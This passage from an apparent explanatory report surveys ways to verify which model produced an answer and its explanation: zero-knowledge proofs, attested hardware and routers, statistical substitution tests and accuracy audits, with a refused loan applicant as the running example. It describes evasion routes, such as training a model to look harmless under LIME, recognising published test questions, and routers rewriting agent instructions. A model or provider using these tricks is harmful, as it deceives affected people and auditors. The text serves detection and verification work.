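The 9 hides the income weight because any other weight could have produced it. For example, a weight of 1 with a random number of 6 also gives 9. With numbers this small, the lender could find that second pair and switch to it, so the commitment is not binding. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

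The lender also has to publish the commitment where everyone can see it. Otherwise, the lender could send each applicant a different commitment and use a different model for each.

### Proving a statement about the secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince an applicant that its secret weights match the commitment and produce a particular score. The proof is *complete*, meaning an honest lender can always convince the applicant, and *sound*, meaning a lender making a false statement has only a negligible chance of convincing anyone. It is also *zero-knowledge*, meaning the applicant learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

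The lender's formula is simple enough to prove with the two commitments above. Our applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 8, in tenths. They raise the income commitment to the fifth power and the debt commitment to the eighth, then multiply:

9⁵ × 13⁸ = 16

Multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, so 16 must be a commitment to 5 × 6 + 8 × (−9) = −42, which is the score of −0.42 in hundredths. The combined random number is 5 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 36. The lender reveals −42 and 36, and the applicant checks that 2^−42 × 3^36 is also 16. The score alone doesn't reveal the weights, because weights of −0.2 and −0.4 would give this applicant the same result.

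However, −42 and 2 are 44 apart, so they count as the same number when powers repeat every 11 steps. The lender could have claimed a score of +0.02, an approval, and passed the check. Using larger numbers solves the problem here, but a big network has many sums that can grow large. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) sets limits on every quantity in a language model so that none can wrap around this way.

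A zero-knowledge proof also cannot keep the model secret if the explanations reveal it. If the lender's letter includes the Shapley values, the applicant can divide them by the income and debt they entered and recover both weights. The applicant then has the whole formula, even though the proof itself leaked nothing. Yadav and colleagues therefore promise only that their proof reveals nothing more than the predictions and explanations already do.

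Multiplying commitments together works for weighted sums but not for a whole neural network. Instead, software translates the network's computation into a long list of whole-number equations, and the provider proves that it knows secret values that satisfy them all. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that these equations usually reveal the network's layout, leaving only the weights secret.

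### Proving a LIME explanation

ExpProof, built by Yadav and colleagues, applies these tools to LIME. Before anyone requests a loan, the lender commits to its model's weights and to a random number r₁. The network's architecture is public. LIME's settings can also be public, or the lender can commit to them.

LIME's result depends on the random variations it tries, so a lender that chose them could draw many sets and keep whichever gave the most convenient reasons. In ExpProof, the lender fixes one random number, r₁, before seeing a second, r₂, which the applicant sends with the application. A hash function turns r₁ + r₂ into as many random-looking numbers as LIME needs. Because the applicant never sees r₁ and the lender can't change it after seeing r₂, neither can control which variations LIME tries. The applicant's own software must choose r₂, because a broker working with the lender could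 choose it to produce a convenient sample.

Next, the lender runs its network on the real application and on every variation, and proves that each output came from the committed weights. This stops the lender from making the decision with one model and explaining another. Proving an explanation takes much more computation than proving a decision because 300 variations mean 300 more runs to prove.

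LIME then fits a linear model to those outputs, which normally takes a search. Repeating the search inside a proof would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues have the lender prove that its answer is good enough. Leaving out LIME's distance weights, the fit minimises

l(w) = (1/2n) · ‖Xw − y‖² + α · ‖w‖₁

where X contains the n variations, y the network's outputs, w the coefficients, and α sets the penalty for large coefficients. There is a second formula,

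g(v) = −(n/2) · ‖v‖² − vᵀy

which is never higher than the lowest possible value of l, provided that no entry of Xᵀv is larger than α in size. The lender supplies a w and a v. If l(w) − g(v), called the duality gap, is at most some small tolerance ε, then w is within ε of the best possible fit.

Suppose there is only one variation, with a feature value of 1 and an output of 0.6, and α is 0.1. The best coefficient is 0.5, which gives l = 0.055. Choosing v = −0.1 gives g = 0.055 as well, so the gap is zero and the applicant can be sure no other coefficient fits better. If the lender reported 0.2 instead, l would be 0.10. No permitted v raises g above 0.055, so the gap would be at least 0.045 and the proof would fail at any tolerance below 0.045.

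The applicant should still check the tolerance, because a small error in l can correspond to a larger one in the coefficients. If the variations have a standard deviation of 0.2, as in some of the experiments, a tolerance of 0.001 would be just large enough for our lender to report a slightly larger coefficient for income than for debt, even though the true sizes are 0.6 for income and 0.9 for debt.

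Finally, the lender proves that it reported the features with the largest coefficients, five of them in the experiments.

### What an explanation costs to prove

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on US census records and two credit datasets. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, with several hundred weights in total. They also tested random forests of five or six decision trees. The table shows the average computational overhead with 300 variations per explanation, on a server with 64 processors.

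| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

BorderLIME is a variant of LIME for applicants who are far from the pass mark. If every variation of an application leads to a refusal, LIME has nothing to explain. BorderLIME moves away from the real application in several random directions, one small step at a time, until the verdict changes. It then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed. The lender has to prove the network's output at these extra steps too, which accounts for much of the added time. In the experiments, BorderLIME's explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's.

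This overhead seems acceptable for a loan. The lender does nearly all the computation, and the applicant can check the proof in a fraction of a second. The lender could send its decision immediately and the proof a few minutes later. The proof software required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percent. The proof covers the rounded network, so the lender has to use that version for its decisions as well.

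ExpProof would stop several of the tricks from earlier sections. The lender that secretly penalised one district could not explain its refusals with an invented formula, because it could not prove that the formula came from LIME. It also could not switch models after an audit without publishing a new commitment.

The lender could still try many neighbourhood widths before announcing which one it would use, or commit to a model that it had trained to look harmless under LIME. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot prevent this, because the lender would be running the correct procedure on the committed model. They also list faithfulness and stability as separate requirements that their proof does not establish. An applicant with a valid proof knows that LIME produced the reasons, but those reasons may still describe the model badly.

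### From hundreds of weights to billions

ExpProof relies on a software library called ezkl, which has trouble with larger networks. In tests reported in *NanoZK* (2026), ezkl ran out of memory on a 64 GB machine when proving parts of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, at widths above 512. Large language models are several thousand units wide. NanoZK avoids the problem by proving each part of the network separately, and each proof is under 4 KB.

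Proving that a language model produced an output is slow on ordinary processors, even for an old model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times for GPT-2, a 2019 model. With a context of just 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), a proof took 104 seconds for the smallest version and 526 seconds for the "Large" one.

Provers designed for graphics processors are much faster. Two appeared in November 2026: Sable, by Solberg, and FlashProve, by Anthropic and outside cryptographers. The table compares them using Solberg's figures, except for FlashProve's overhead, which comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

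| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights used per token | about 32 billion | 16 billion of 401 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | about 111 tokens per second |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Proof size | 135 MiB | about 19 MB |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| What a proof checks | Every token of the reply | One token, by default |

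Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar overhead for FlashProve, 70 to 95 times. The two overheads in the table are not directly comparable because Solberg's baseline was Sable's own software for running the model, while FlashProve's was a fast commercial-style server. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents.

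The row about secrecy matters most to a provider with a secret model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable in its current form suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. After that, the provider has to make a new commitment, and recipients would want evidence that it contained the same model.

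The last row matters for explanations. By default, FlashProve proves that one token was the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, this setting also accepts a shortened reply as complete. Suppose a model wrote that it had recommended a refusal because of debt, and added in the next sentence that the applicant's district had also counted. A provider could drop the second sentence and still prove the rest. Sable's proof would expose the cut because it covers the point at which the model stopped.

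If a language model explains itself in the same reply as its answer, a proof of the whole reply covers the explanation with no extra computation. The proof shows that the model wrote those words, not that they are true. A LIME explanation would take far more time and money. Running 300 variations of a 4,096-token prompt through Sable one at a time would take nearly eight hours and cost about $19, and proving LIME's fit would add to that.

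### Proving a slightly different model

Both systems use a whole-number version of the model for their proofs, because a proof needs one correct answer. Language models normally run on rounded decimals, which make the result depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and then 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can change which word comes next.

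The whole-number versions are close to the originals but not the same. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These differences seem to affect the quality of the answers less. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

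Song objects that such proofs do not cover the model that customers use. An honest provider that served the original and tried to prove its answers with the whole-number version would sometimes fail. Solberg proposes that the provider serve the whole-number version to everyone. That would make the proof exact, but the provider would have to give up its usual software and accept any loss of quality.

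### Checking one path through the network

All these systems prove every step of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a small random sample of steps instead, which reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights in advance. When it answers a question, it also commits to the *trace*, the list of values that all the network's units took while producing the answer. Both commitments use Merkle trees, which hash the numbers in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. The provider can later reveal any single number with the hashes that connect it to that final value, about 20 hashes for a list of a million numbers.

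The client then picks a random unit in the output layer. The provider reveals that unit's value aⱼ, the values aᵢ of the units that feed into it, and the weights wᵢⱼ between them. The client checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ)

where φ is the network's fixed non-linear function. Then the client picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking units scattered around the network. But they found that two models' values usually diverge only in the later layers, so many of those checks would pass even if the provider had used the wrong model. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at an input that the client already knows.

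In tests on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the path check always distinguished models that behaved very differently. The researchers also tried to forge traces that would pass, for instance by swapping the most and least likely next tokens and adjusting the internal values to fit. No attempt succeeded on any of the millions of paths they examined.

The protocol does not guarantee that it will catch every kind of cheating. The guarantee the researchers call *other-model soundness* covers a provider that runs a substitute model and reports its trace honestly. *Full soundness* would also cover a provider that makes up any output and trace. Anchuri and colleagues show that checking a single path cannot provide full soundness. If a provider changes one value in a layer of N units, a random path passes through that unit with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 units, a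 95% chance of finding the change would require about 12,000 random paths.

Anchuri and colleagues say their guarantee extends to full soundness when the model gives a yes-or-no answer, since the provider can then only flip the answer. This seems too optimistic, because a lender with a neural network could turn an approval into a refusal by altering one value in the layer just before the output. Everything after that value would be consistent, and checking a single path would catch the change only one time in N.

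The protocol is better suited to catching a provider that routinely runs a cheaper model to save money, because each of the many requests it cheats on is another chance to catch it. It is less suited to checking an explanation, where the provider may only want to replace the word "debt" with "income". The researchers expect the path check to be very unlikely to detect subtle changes to a language model's output, and they leave that problem open. The protocol also reveals real weights along each path, so a provider with a secret model would need a zero-knowledge version.

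Song's FlashProve-Next combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs and works with the floating-point numbers that providers normally use. It samples blocks of computation and generated tokens, and accepts each one if rounding could explain any discrepancy. By default, each of three groups gets 105 checks. A provider that cheated on half the blocks in a group would pass all of that group's checks with probability 2^−105. Song wants the probability this low because a provider could secretly retry up to 2^64 times to get a favourable sample.

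However, the default settings allow a provider to skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to one tenth raises the number of checks to 691 per group, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song also states that the system is not meant to catch small changes to the text by a provider that has run the full model. It could therefore show that the declared model did most of the computation but miss a one-word change to the reason for a refusal. So far, Song has tested the system mainly on small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

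Other shortcuts involve similar trade-offs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method for services that already compute on encrypted or divided data to protect customers' privacy. In tests on Llama-2-7B, this method was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method, but its guarantees are weaker.

### Proving how the lender trained its model

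Yadav and colleagues suggest that a proof of training could deal with models trained to look harmless. The provider would commit to its training data and final weights, then prove that a publicly known training procedure produces those weights from that data. Anyone could then see whether the procedure contained a term that rewarded innocent-looking explanations.

Training takes far more computation than answering one question, so proofs of training have mostly covered small models or samples of the computation. Balan and colleagues review several systems. One, zkDL, proves a single training step in under a second for a network with 10 million weights. Another, VeriML, checks randomly chosen steps. For a small image classifier, it needed 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that took 1.5 seconds to run. ZKAudit can prove both the training and further facts about the finished model. Its estimated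 costs range from $108 for checking whether the training data included copyrighted material to $8,456 for an audit of how the model would have differed with other data.

The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends to language models with up to 13 billion weights. For 512 tokens of text, the proof took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion weights. At that rate, proving a training run of a trillion tokens for the largest model would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware. Either provers will have to become much faster, or checks will have to be limited to samples.

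Even a complete proof of training might not stop a lender from hiding a biased model, because the training data can stay secret. The lender could keep the public training procedure unchanged and add thousands of artificial applicants to its data, labelled by a harmless rule that ignores district. Ordinary training could then produce a network that treats LIME's artificial variations fairly and real applicants unfairly. Balan and colleagues also warn that honest training can still produce a biased model. If the lender's past records cover only people who received loans, a proof of training will confirm that the lender used those records, even though they leave out everyone who was refused.

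### Linking the proofs together

A proof of training shows that a properly trained model exists, but an applicant also needs to know that this was the model that refused them. Balan and colleagues propose linking all the stages from raw data to final output, including later removal of someone's data from the model. Each stage would check the previous stage's commitments, do its own work, commit to the results, and prove that it did all this correctly.

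For the lender, this would mean committing to its loan records, proving that training on them produced the committed weights, and then using the same commitment in every proof it sent to applicants. With linked proofs, the lender would have to prove the training only once, whereas a single combined proof would require it to prove the training again for each applicant.

When Balan and colleagues published their plan in 2025, nobody had built the whole chain of proofs. One obstacle is that proof systems round numbers differently. If the training proof covers weights with six decimal places and the explanation proof covers weights with four, the two commitments won't match. The lender would then need another proof that one set of weights is a rounded version of the other. ZKAudit shows that proofs can be linked, since it uses compatible ones for training and for outputs.

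These proofs also reveal the model's layout and the training procedure, which many companies regard as trade secrets. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue a certificate. The applicant would then have to trust the regulator instead of checking the proof.

The original data is the hardest part of the chain to secure. A commitment to the loan records prevents the lender from changing them later, but it doesn't show that they were true. Cameras can already sign photographs as they take them, and Balan and colleagues describe proofs that the only edits to a signed image were cropping or resizing. Repayment records would need a similar signature from someone other than the lender, such as the bank that handled the payments.

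## Can trusted hardware or statistical tests show which model answered?

Some processors can sign a report of the program they are running, so a recipient can check which model produced a particular answer and explanation. This usually reduces a language model's speed by less than a fifth, far less than a zero-knowledge proof does, but the recipient has to trust the processor's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. Statistical tests of a model's answers need no help from the provider and can cost less than five cents. They can expose a provider or router that regularly substitutes another model, but they can't show which model produced any single answer.

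### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the lender runs its model on a server whose processor can protect part of its memory from everyone else, including the server's operating system and administrators. Engineers call this protected area a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Remote attestation lets the refused applicant's software check what is running there:

1. The lender puts its formula and its explanation procedure into one program and publishes the program's hash.
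2. When the program starts, the processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded. This hash is the *measurement*.
3. The applicant's software sends a nonce, so that a broker cannot reuse an old report, and the program creates an encryption key for the connection.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the encryption key. The manufacturer certifies the processor's signing key.
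5. The applicant's software checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the published hash. If everything matches, it sends the application, encrypted so that only this program can read it.

The report has to include the encryption key because otherwise a broker could pass on a genuine report from the lender's server while processing the application on its own computer.

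Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which Intel's processor and NVIDIA's GPUs each produce a signed report, and the hardware encrypts everything that passes between them.

The measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. If the lender's program reads the weights from disk later, the lender could swap them without changing the measurement, unless the program checks their hash.

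### What the protection costs

Three studies compared the same language models with the protection on and off. One is by Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used a server rented from Google Cloud. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test as part of a study of substituted models.

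| Study | Model and hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200 GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200 GPUs | about 3% |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one H100, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, one H100, one request at a time | 15.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100 | 15.0% |
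| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed instead of the normal one. They also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word.

Much of the slowdown from trusted hardware depends on the software. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to cross an encrypted channel. Unmodified software could lose 30% to 40% of its throughput. Bundling the instructions and patching the software brought the loss on a single GPU below 1%. They did not measure how long attestation takes, but this check happens only once per connection.

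### Whom the recipient has to trust

Cai and colleagues describe trusted hardware as moving the recipient's trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer. The recipient also needs a reason to trust the program, because the measurement only identifies it. If the lender's program contained a hidden penalty for one district, the processor would still measure it correctly, and the result would match the published hash. Somebody has to read the program first. If the lender wants to keep its formula secret, an auditor could read the program privately and confirm its hash, and each applicant could then check that the lender was still using the same program.

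The lender may also own the server, which would give it physical access. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with such access could extract a server's attestation keys by tapping its memory connections. Intel and AMD responded that their products don't protect against physical attacks. With a stolen key, the lender could sign a report for a program it was not running. Renting the server from a cloud company would make this harder, since the lender would need the company's help.

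### Putting the router inside the hardware

A router that offers attestation can help a provider that doesn't. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents a router called AEGIS, which runs only its message-handling code inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Billing and account selection stay outside, where the operator sees only encrypted messages. The measured code includes a fixed list of providers' addresses, so the operator cannot send messages anywhere else.

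A small program on the user's computer checks the measurement before sending anything. The user can get the expected value by rebuilding the published source code. To make this practical, the researchers kept the trusted code to 851 lines. They planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to review it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

The researchers also tried four kinds of router attack, including rewriting instructions to an agent and stealing passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, compared with 3.7 for the same code running without protection. Opening a connection took a further 12 milliseconds.

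Unlike Luo and colleagues' signatures, AEGIS also protects the explanatory text, because it passes on every byte unchanged. But it checks the provider's identity only through the provider's ordinary web certificate and assumes that the provider is honest, so it shows that an answer came from the provider but not which model the provider used.

### Comparing samples of answers

Without attestation, a user can still compare a service's answers with those of the real model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

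Asking a model for its name doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues gave three non-Llama models a hidden instruction to say they were Llama, which made them much less likely to identify themselves correctly. Even without the instruction, models typically gave the right family but not the right size.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a more careful method in 2024, called model equality testing. It asks whether two samples of answers could have come from the same distribution. As Cai and colleagues present it, the test calculates

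MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference model, y and y′ are answers from the service, and E is the average over random pairs. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token.

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-word reason for a refusal. The reference model answers "debt" 80% of the time and "income" otherwise, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The test adds the first two probabilities and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Identical distributions would give zero. Real samples vary by chance, so the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times and recalculates the value for each split.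 If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

Cai and colleagues tried this on quantised models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save money. They used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, the test usually caught the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. It did better on the larger models, but not when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the quantised version. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar effect of size in data that Gao and colleagues released. A simple text classifier recognised 8-bit quantisation almost perfectly in a 70-billion-weight model, but did no better than chance on an 8-billion-weight model.

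### A 250-question audit

Newer tests are better at detecting a completely different model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a number from a list, 50 times each. They compare the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers to each prompt.

Suppose the real model picked the number 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers, but the router's model picked it in only 20 of 50. If both samples came from one distribution, we would expect about 34 sevens from the router. A chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the counts in both samples. Here, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100,000 audits. Miao and colleagues then combine the results for the five questions so that one very clear difference isn't lost among four weak ones.

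They tested 16 current models, each posing as every other. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus a one-time cost of up to 96 cents to collect the reference answers. The accuracy figure is a poor measure of false alarms because it averages 15 substitutions with one honest case. Even if the test wrongly flagged an honest router 7% of the time, rather than the intended 5%, the average could still be above 99.5%.

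False alarms became much more common when a router used the right model with different settings. With added instructions, such as to answer in lower case, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A failed audit is therefore good evidence that something changed the answers, but a user should rule out different settings before accusing the router of substituting the model.

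Miao and colleagues also simulated routers that substitute another model for only some requests. With 250 answers, they estimated the substituted share with a typical error of about six percentage points when the true share was half. However, their simulated routers treated the test questions like any others. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how a provider could evade such tests by recognising published test questions and sending them to the real model, or by training a cheap model to imitate the real one's answers to short questions.

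None of these tests would reveal whether a broker had changed one word in the applicant's letter, because they examine a service's typical answers to test questions, which the broker could leave unchanged.

### Repeating the calculation

Someone who has the model's weights can check real answers instead of test questions. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that a language model's random choices are repeatable if the checker knows the random seed. The model gives each possible next token a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. The checker runs the model on the finished text with the same seed and calculates

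gap = (checker's highest total) − (total for the token the provider returned)

Suppose "debt" has a score of 2.0 and noise of −0.1, while "income" has 1.5 and 0.2. The totals are 1.9 and 1.7, so the model should write "debt". If the provider returned "income", the gap would be 0.2. Honest providers also produce small gaps, because computers round numbers differently, but over 98% of tokens match exactly.

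Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, allowing false alarms in 1% of cases. With 300 tokens, they could tell a 4-bit quantised model from the original almost perfectly. They typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect quantisation of only the model's working memory. For one model, they could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting when the unaltered runs used for comparison came from different types of GPU.

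For subtle changes, this method checks a batch of answers rather than each one. If a provider replaced "debt" with "income" in one letter, only one token among thousands would show a gap. That gap could look like a rounding error if the model had nearly chosen "income" itself.

Other methods compare the network's internal values, which reveal more than the tokens do. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation this way. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports detecting 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for the earlier method TOPLOC, while adding about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model. But a provider can write any text it likes, run the declared model on that text and report the internal values honestly. The check would pass even though the model never chose those words, so it offers little protection for an explanation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026)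 points out that a provider may also be able to falsify values that nobody checks.

### Turning rounding errors into evidence

All these checks have to tolerate some rounding errors, and a provider could hide small changes among them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) deals with this by measuring how far a run is from an ideal one without rounding. Errors from rounding alone should follow a predictable pattern, while a substituted model should produce larger differences.

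In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tries to remove the need for tolerance for rounding differences. Cankaya found that the order of the additions, which determines the rounding, is nearly always predictable. To predict it, a checker needs to know the exact weights, the hardware and software, how the provider divided the work among GPUs, and how many requests it processed together. In repeated runs under the same conditions, the results matched to the last bit, except for a few quantised models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

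The checker can use an ordinary processor instead of the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on such a processor. In one test of part of a small language model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values.

A single mismatched answer then shows that the provider's records are wrong. To confirm that an explanation's wording came from the model, the checker would also need the random seed and sampling settings. Checking every answer would take a lot of computing, but checking a random sample can deter a provider that cheats regularly. If the provider misreports one answer in 1,000, checking 3,200 answers gives about a 96% chance of catching it. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single falsified explanation in a million.

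### Hidden test inputs

A model's builder may also want to know whether the company hosting the model has changed it. Zhao, Lao and Li (2022), in *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models*, hide a fragile signature in models made of decision trees. They search for inputs where the two most likely answers are almost tied, then slightly adjust the trees so that the model's answer flips on some of them. The builder keeps these inputs secret and later sends them to the host. If someone has modified the model, some of the answers should change.

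For a lender using a tree model, such an input might be an invented applicant whose score the builder lowers from 0.01 to −0.01. Retraining the model would probably change such a borderline score. But the signature would stay intact if someone added a rule that applied only to applicants with a secret promotional code and none of the hidden inputs contained that code. It would also stay intact if the host changed only the explanation software.

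### What each check covers

| Check | What the recipient must trust | Cost | Covers | Covers the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested model | Processor maker, people with physical access, reviewers of the program | Usually under 20% of throughput | Each answer | Yes, if the same program produces it |
| Attested router | The same people, for the router, and the provider | About 6 ms for a small request | Each answer on its way through the router | Yes, against changes by the router |
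| Comparing answers | The reference service, and that test questions get normal treatment | Under 5 cents, plus reference answers | Average behaviour | No |
| Rechecking tokens | A checker with the weights and seed | One extra run per answer checked | A batch of answers | Only if changes are large or frequent |
| Bit-exact rerun | A checker with the weights and full records | A slower rerun per answer checked | Each answer checked | Yes, if it is in the same reply and the checker has the seed |
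| Fragile signature | The model's builder | A few queries | The model when tested | No |

The refused applicant has one letter and no access to the lender's weights, so an attested model suits them best. The lender could run its model and SHAP in the same protected program and include the background data in the measurement, so that it could not choose a different comparison group for each applicant. SHAP needs many extra runs of the model, but each would take only slightly longer than usual.

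## What can an audit establish that an explanation cannot?

An auditor who tests a model on enough fresh, randomly drawn cases can state its error rate to within a known margin, which no explanation can do. The result holds only if the provider finalized its model before it could see the cases. Six of nine published schemes for certifying secret models are at least partly open to manipulation by a provider that prepares for the audit. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but that right does not cover the model's error rate. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 concern catastrophic risks, not everyday accuracy.

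### Counting mistakes

The lender's formula predicts correctly for 95% of applicants in one of its two towns and 55% in the other, but the explanations are identical. An auditor can detect the difference by randomly sampling the year's applicants in each town and counting how often the formula's predictions differed from what happened.

The count will differ a little from the true error rate by chance. If the true rate is e and the auditor finds a rate of ê in n cases, then

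P(|ê − e| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nδ²)

where δ is the margin of error. This is a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use it to work out how many cases an auditor needs. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, 2nδ² is 8, and 2 · exp(−8) is about 0.0007. So if the auditor finds 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases, the true error rate is between 3% and 7%, and fewer than one audit in 1,000 would give a misleading result. With 40,000 cases and a margin of 0.01, 2nδ² is again 8. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many cases.

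Even 1,000 cases from each town would give a margin of about 6 percentage points at the same confidence level, easily enough to tell 5% from 45%. The inequality uses no information about how the model works, so it applies to both a two-weight formula and a huge neural network. It is also cautious because it allows for any error rate; when the true rate is near 5%, chance will rarely move the result of 10,000 cases by more than about 0.7 points.

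Luck and colleagues set the pass mark by adding the margin to the error rate the auditor will accept. If that rate is 5% and the margin is 2 points, a model passes when it gets at most 7% of the cases wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one with a rate above 9% will almost certainly fail. A model between those rates could pass or fail. With 40,000 cases, the pass mark falls to 6%, and a model with a true error rate above 7% will almost certainly fail.

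These margins apply to the whole sample, and the margins for small groups are wider. If 4% of applicants are self-employed, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 400 of them, and the margin for that group is nearly 10 points. Rare faults are harder to detect. If one applicant in 1,000 enters the lender's secret promotional code, the code changes the overall error rate by at most 0.1 points. An audit with a 2-point margin would not detect the altered formula.

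### What the inequality assumes

The cases have to be independent. In the second town they were not, because many applicants lost their jobs when the main employer closed. Suppose 10,000 applicants worked for 200 employers, and each employer's workers either all repaid or all defaulted. The auditor would then have only about 200 independent cases. With a margin of 0.02, the right-hand side of the inequality would be 1.7, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

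The cases also have to come from the same population as the people the lender will use the model on. An audit of the second town finished before the employer closed would have described those applicants correctly but been of little use by the summer. A larger sample would not fix this, so the auditor can only repeat the test as conditions change.

The auditor must also know the right answer for each case. The two branches lent to everybody for a year, but lenders usually don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. To learn this, a lender would have to approve a random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and accept the losses. An auditor can test some properties without these answers. For example, the difference between two groups' approval rates depends only on the decisions, and Luck and colleagues give a similar guarantee for it.

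Finally, the lender must not have used these cases to choose its model. A single model has at most a 0.07% chance of a misleading result with 10,000 cases and a 2-point margin. If the lender tries 1,000 models on the same cases and submits the best, the upper bound on the chance that at least one result is misleading rises to 67%. This can happen without dishonesty when developers keep measuring their progress on the same public test.

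### A certificate that is true and misleading

A dishonest provider that knows the cases in advance can exploit this much more thoroughly. Luck and colleagues describe an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor sends the insurer a set of test cases to check that the insurer's secret model is accurate. The insurer then commits to a model and gives a zero-knowledge proof that this model got at least 95% of the cases right.

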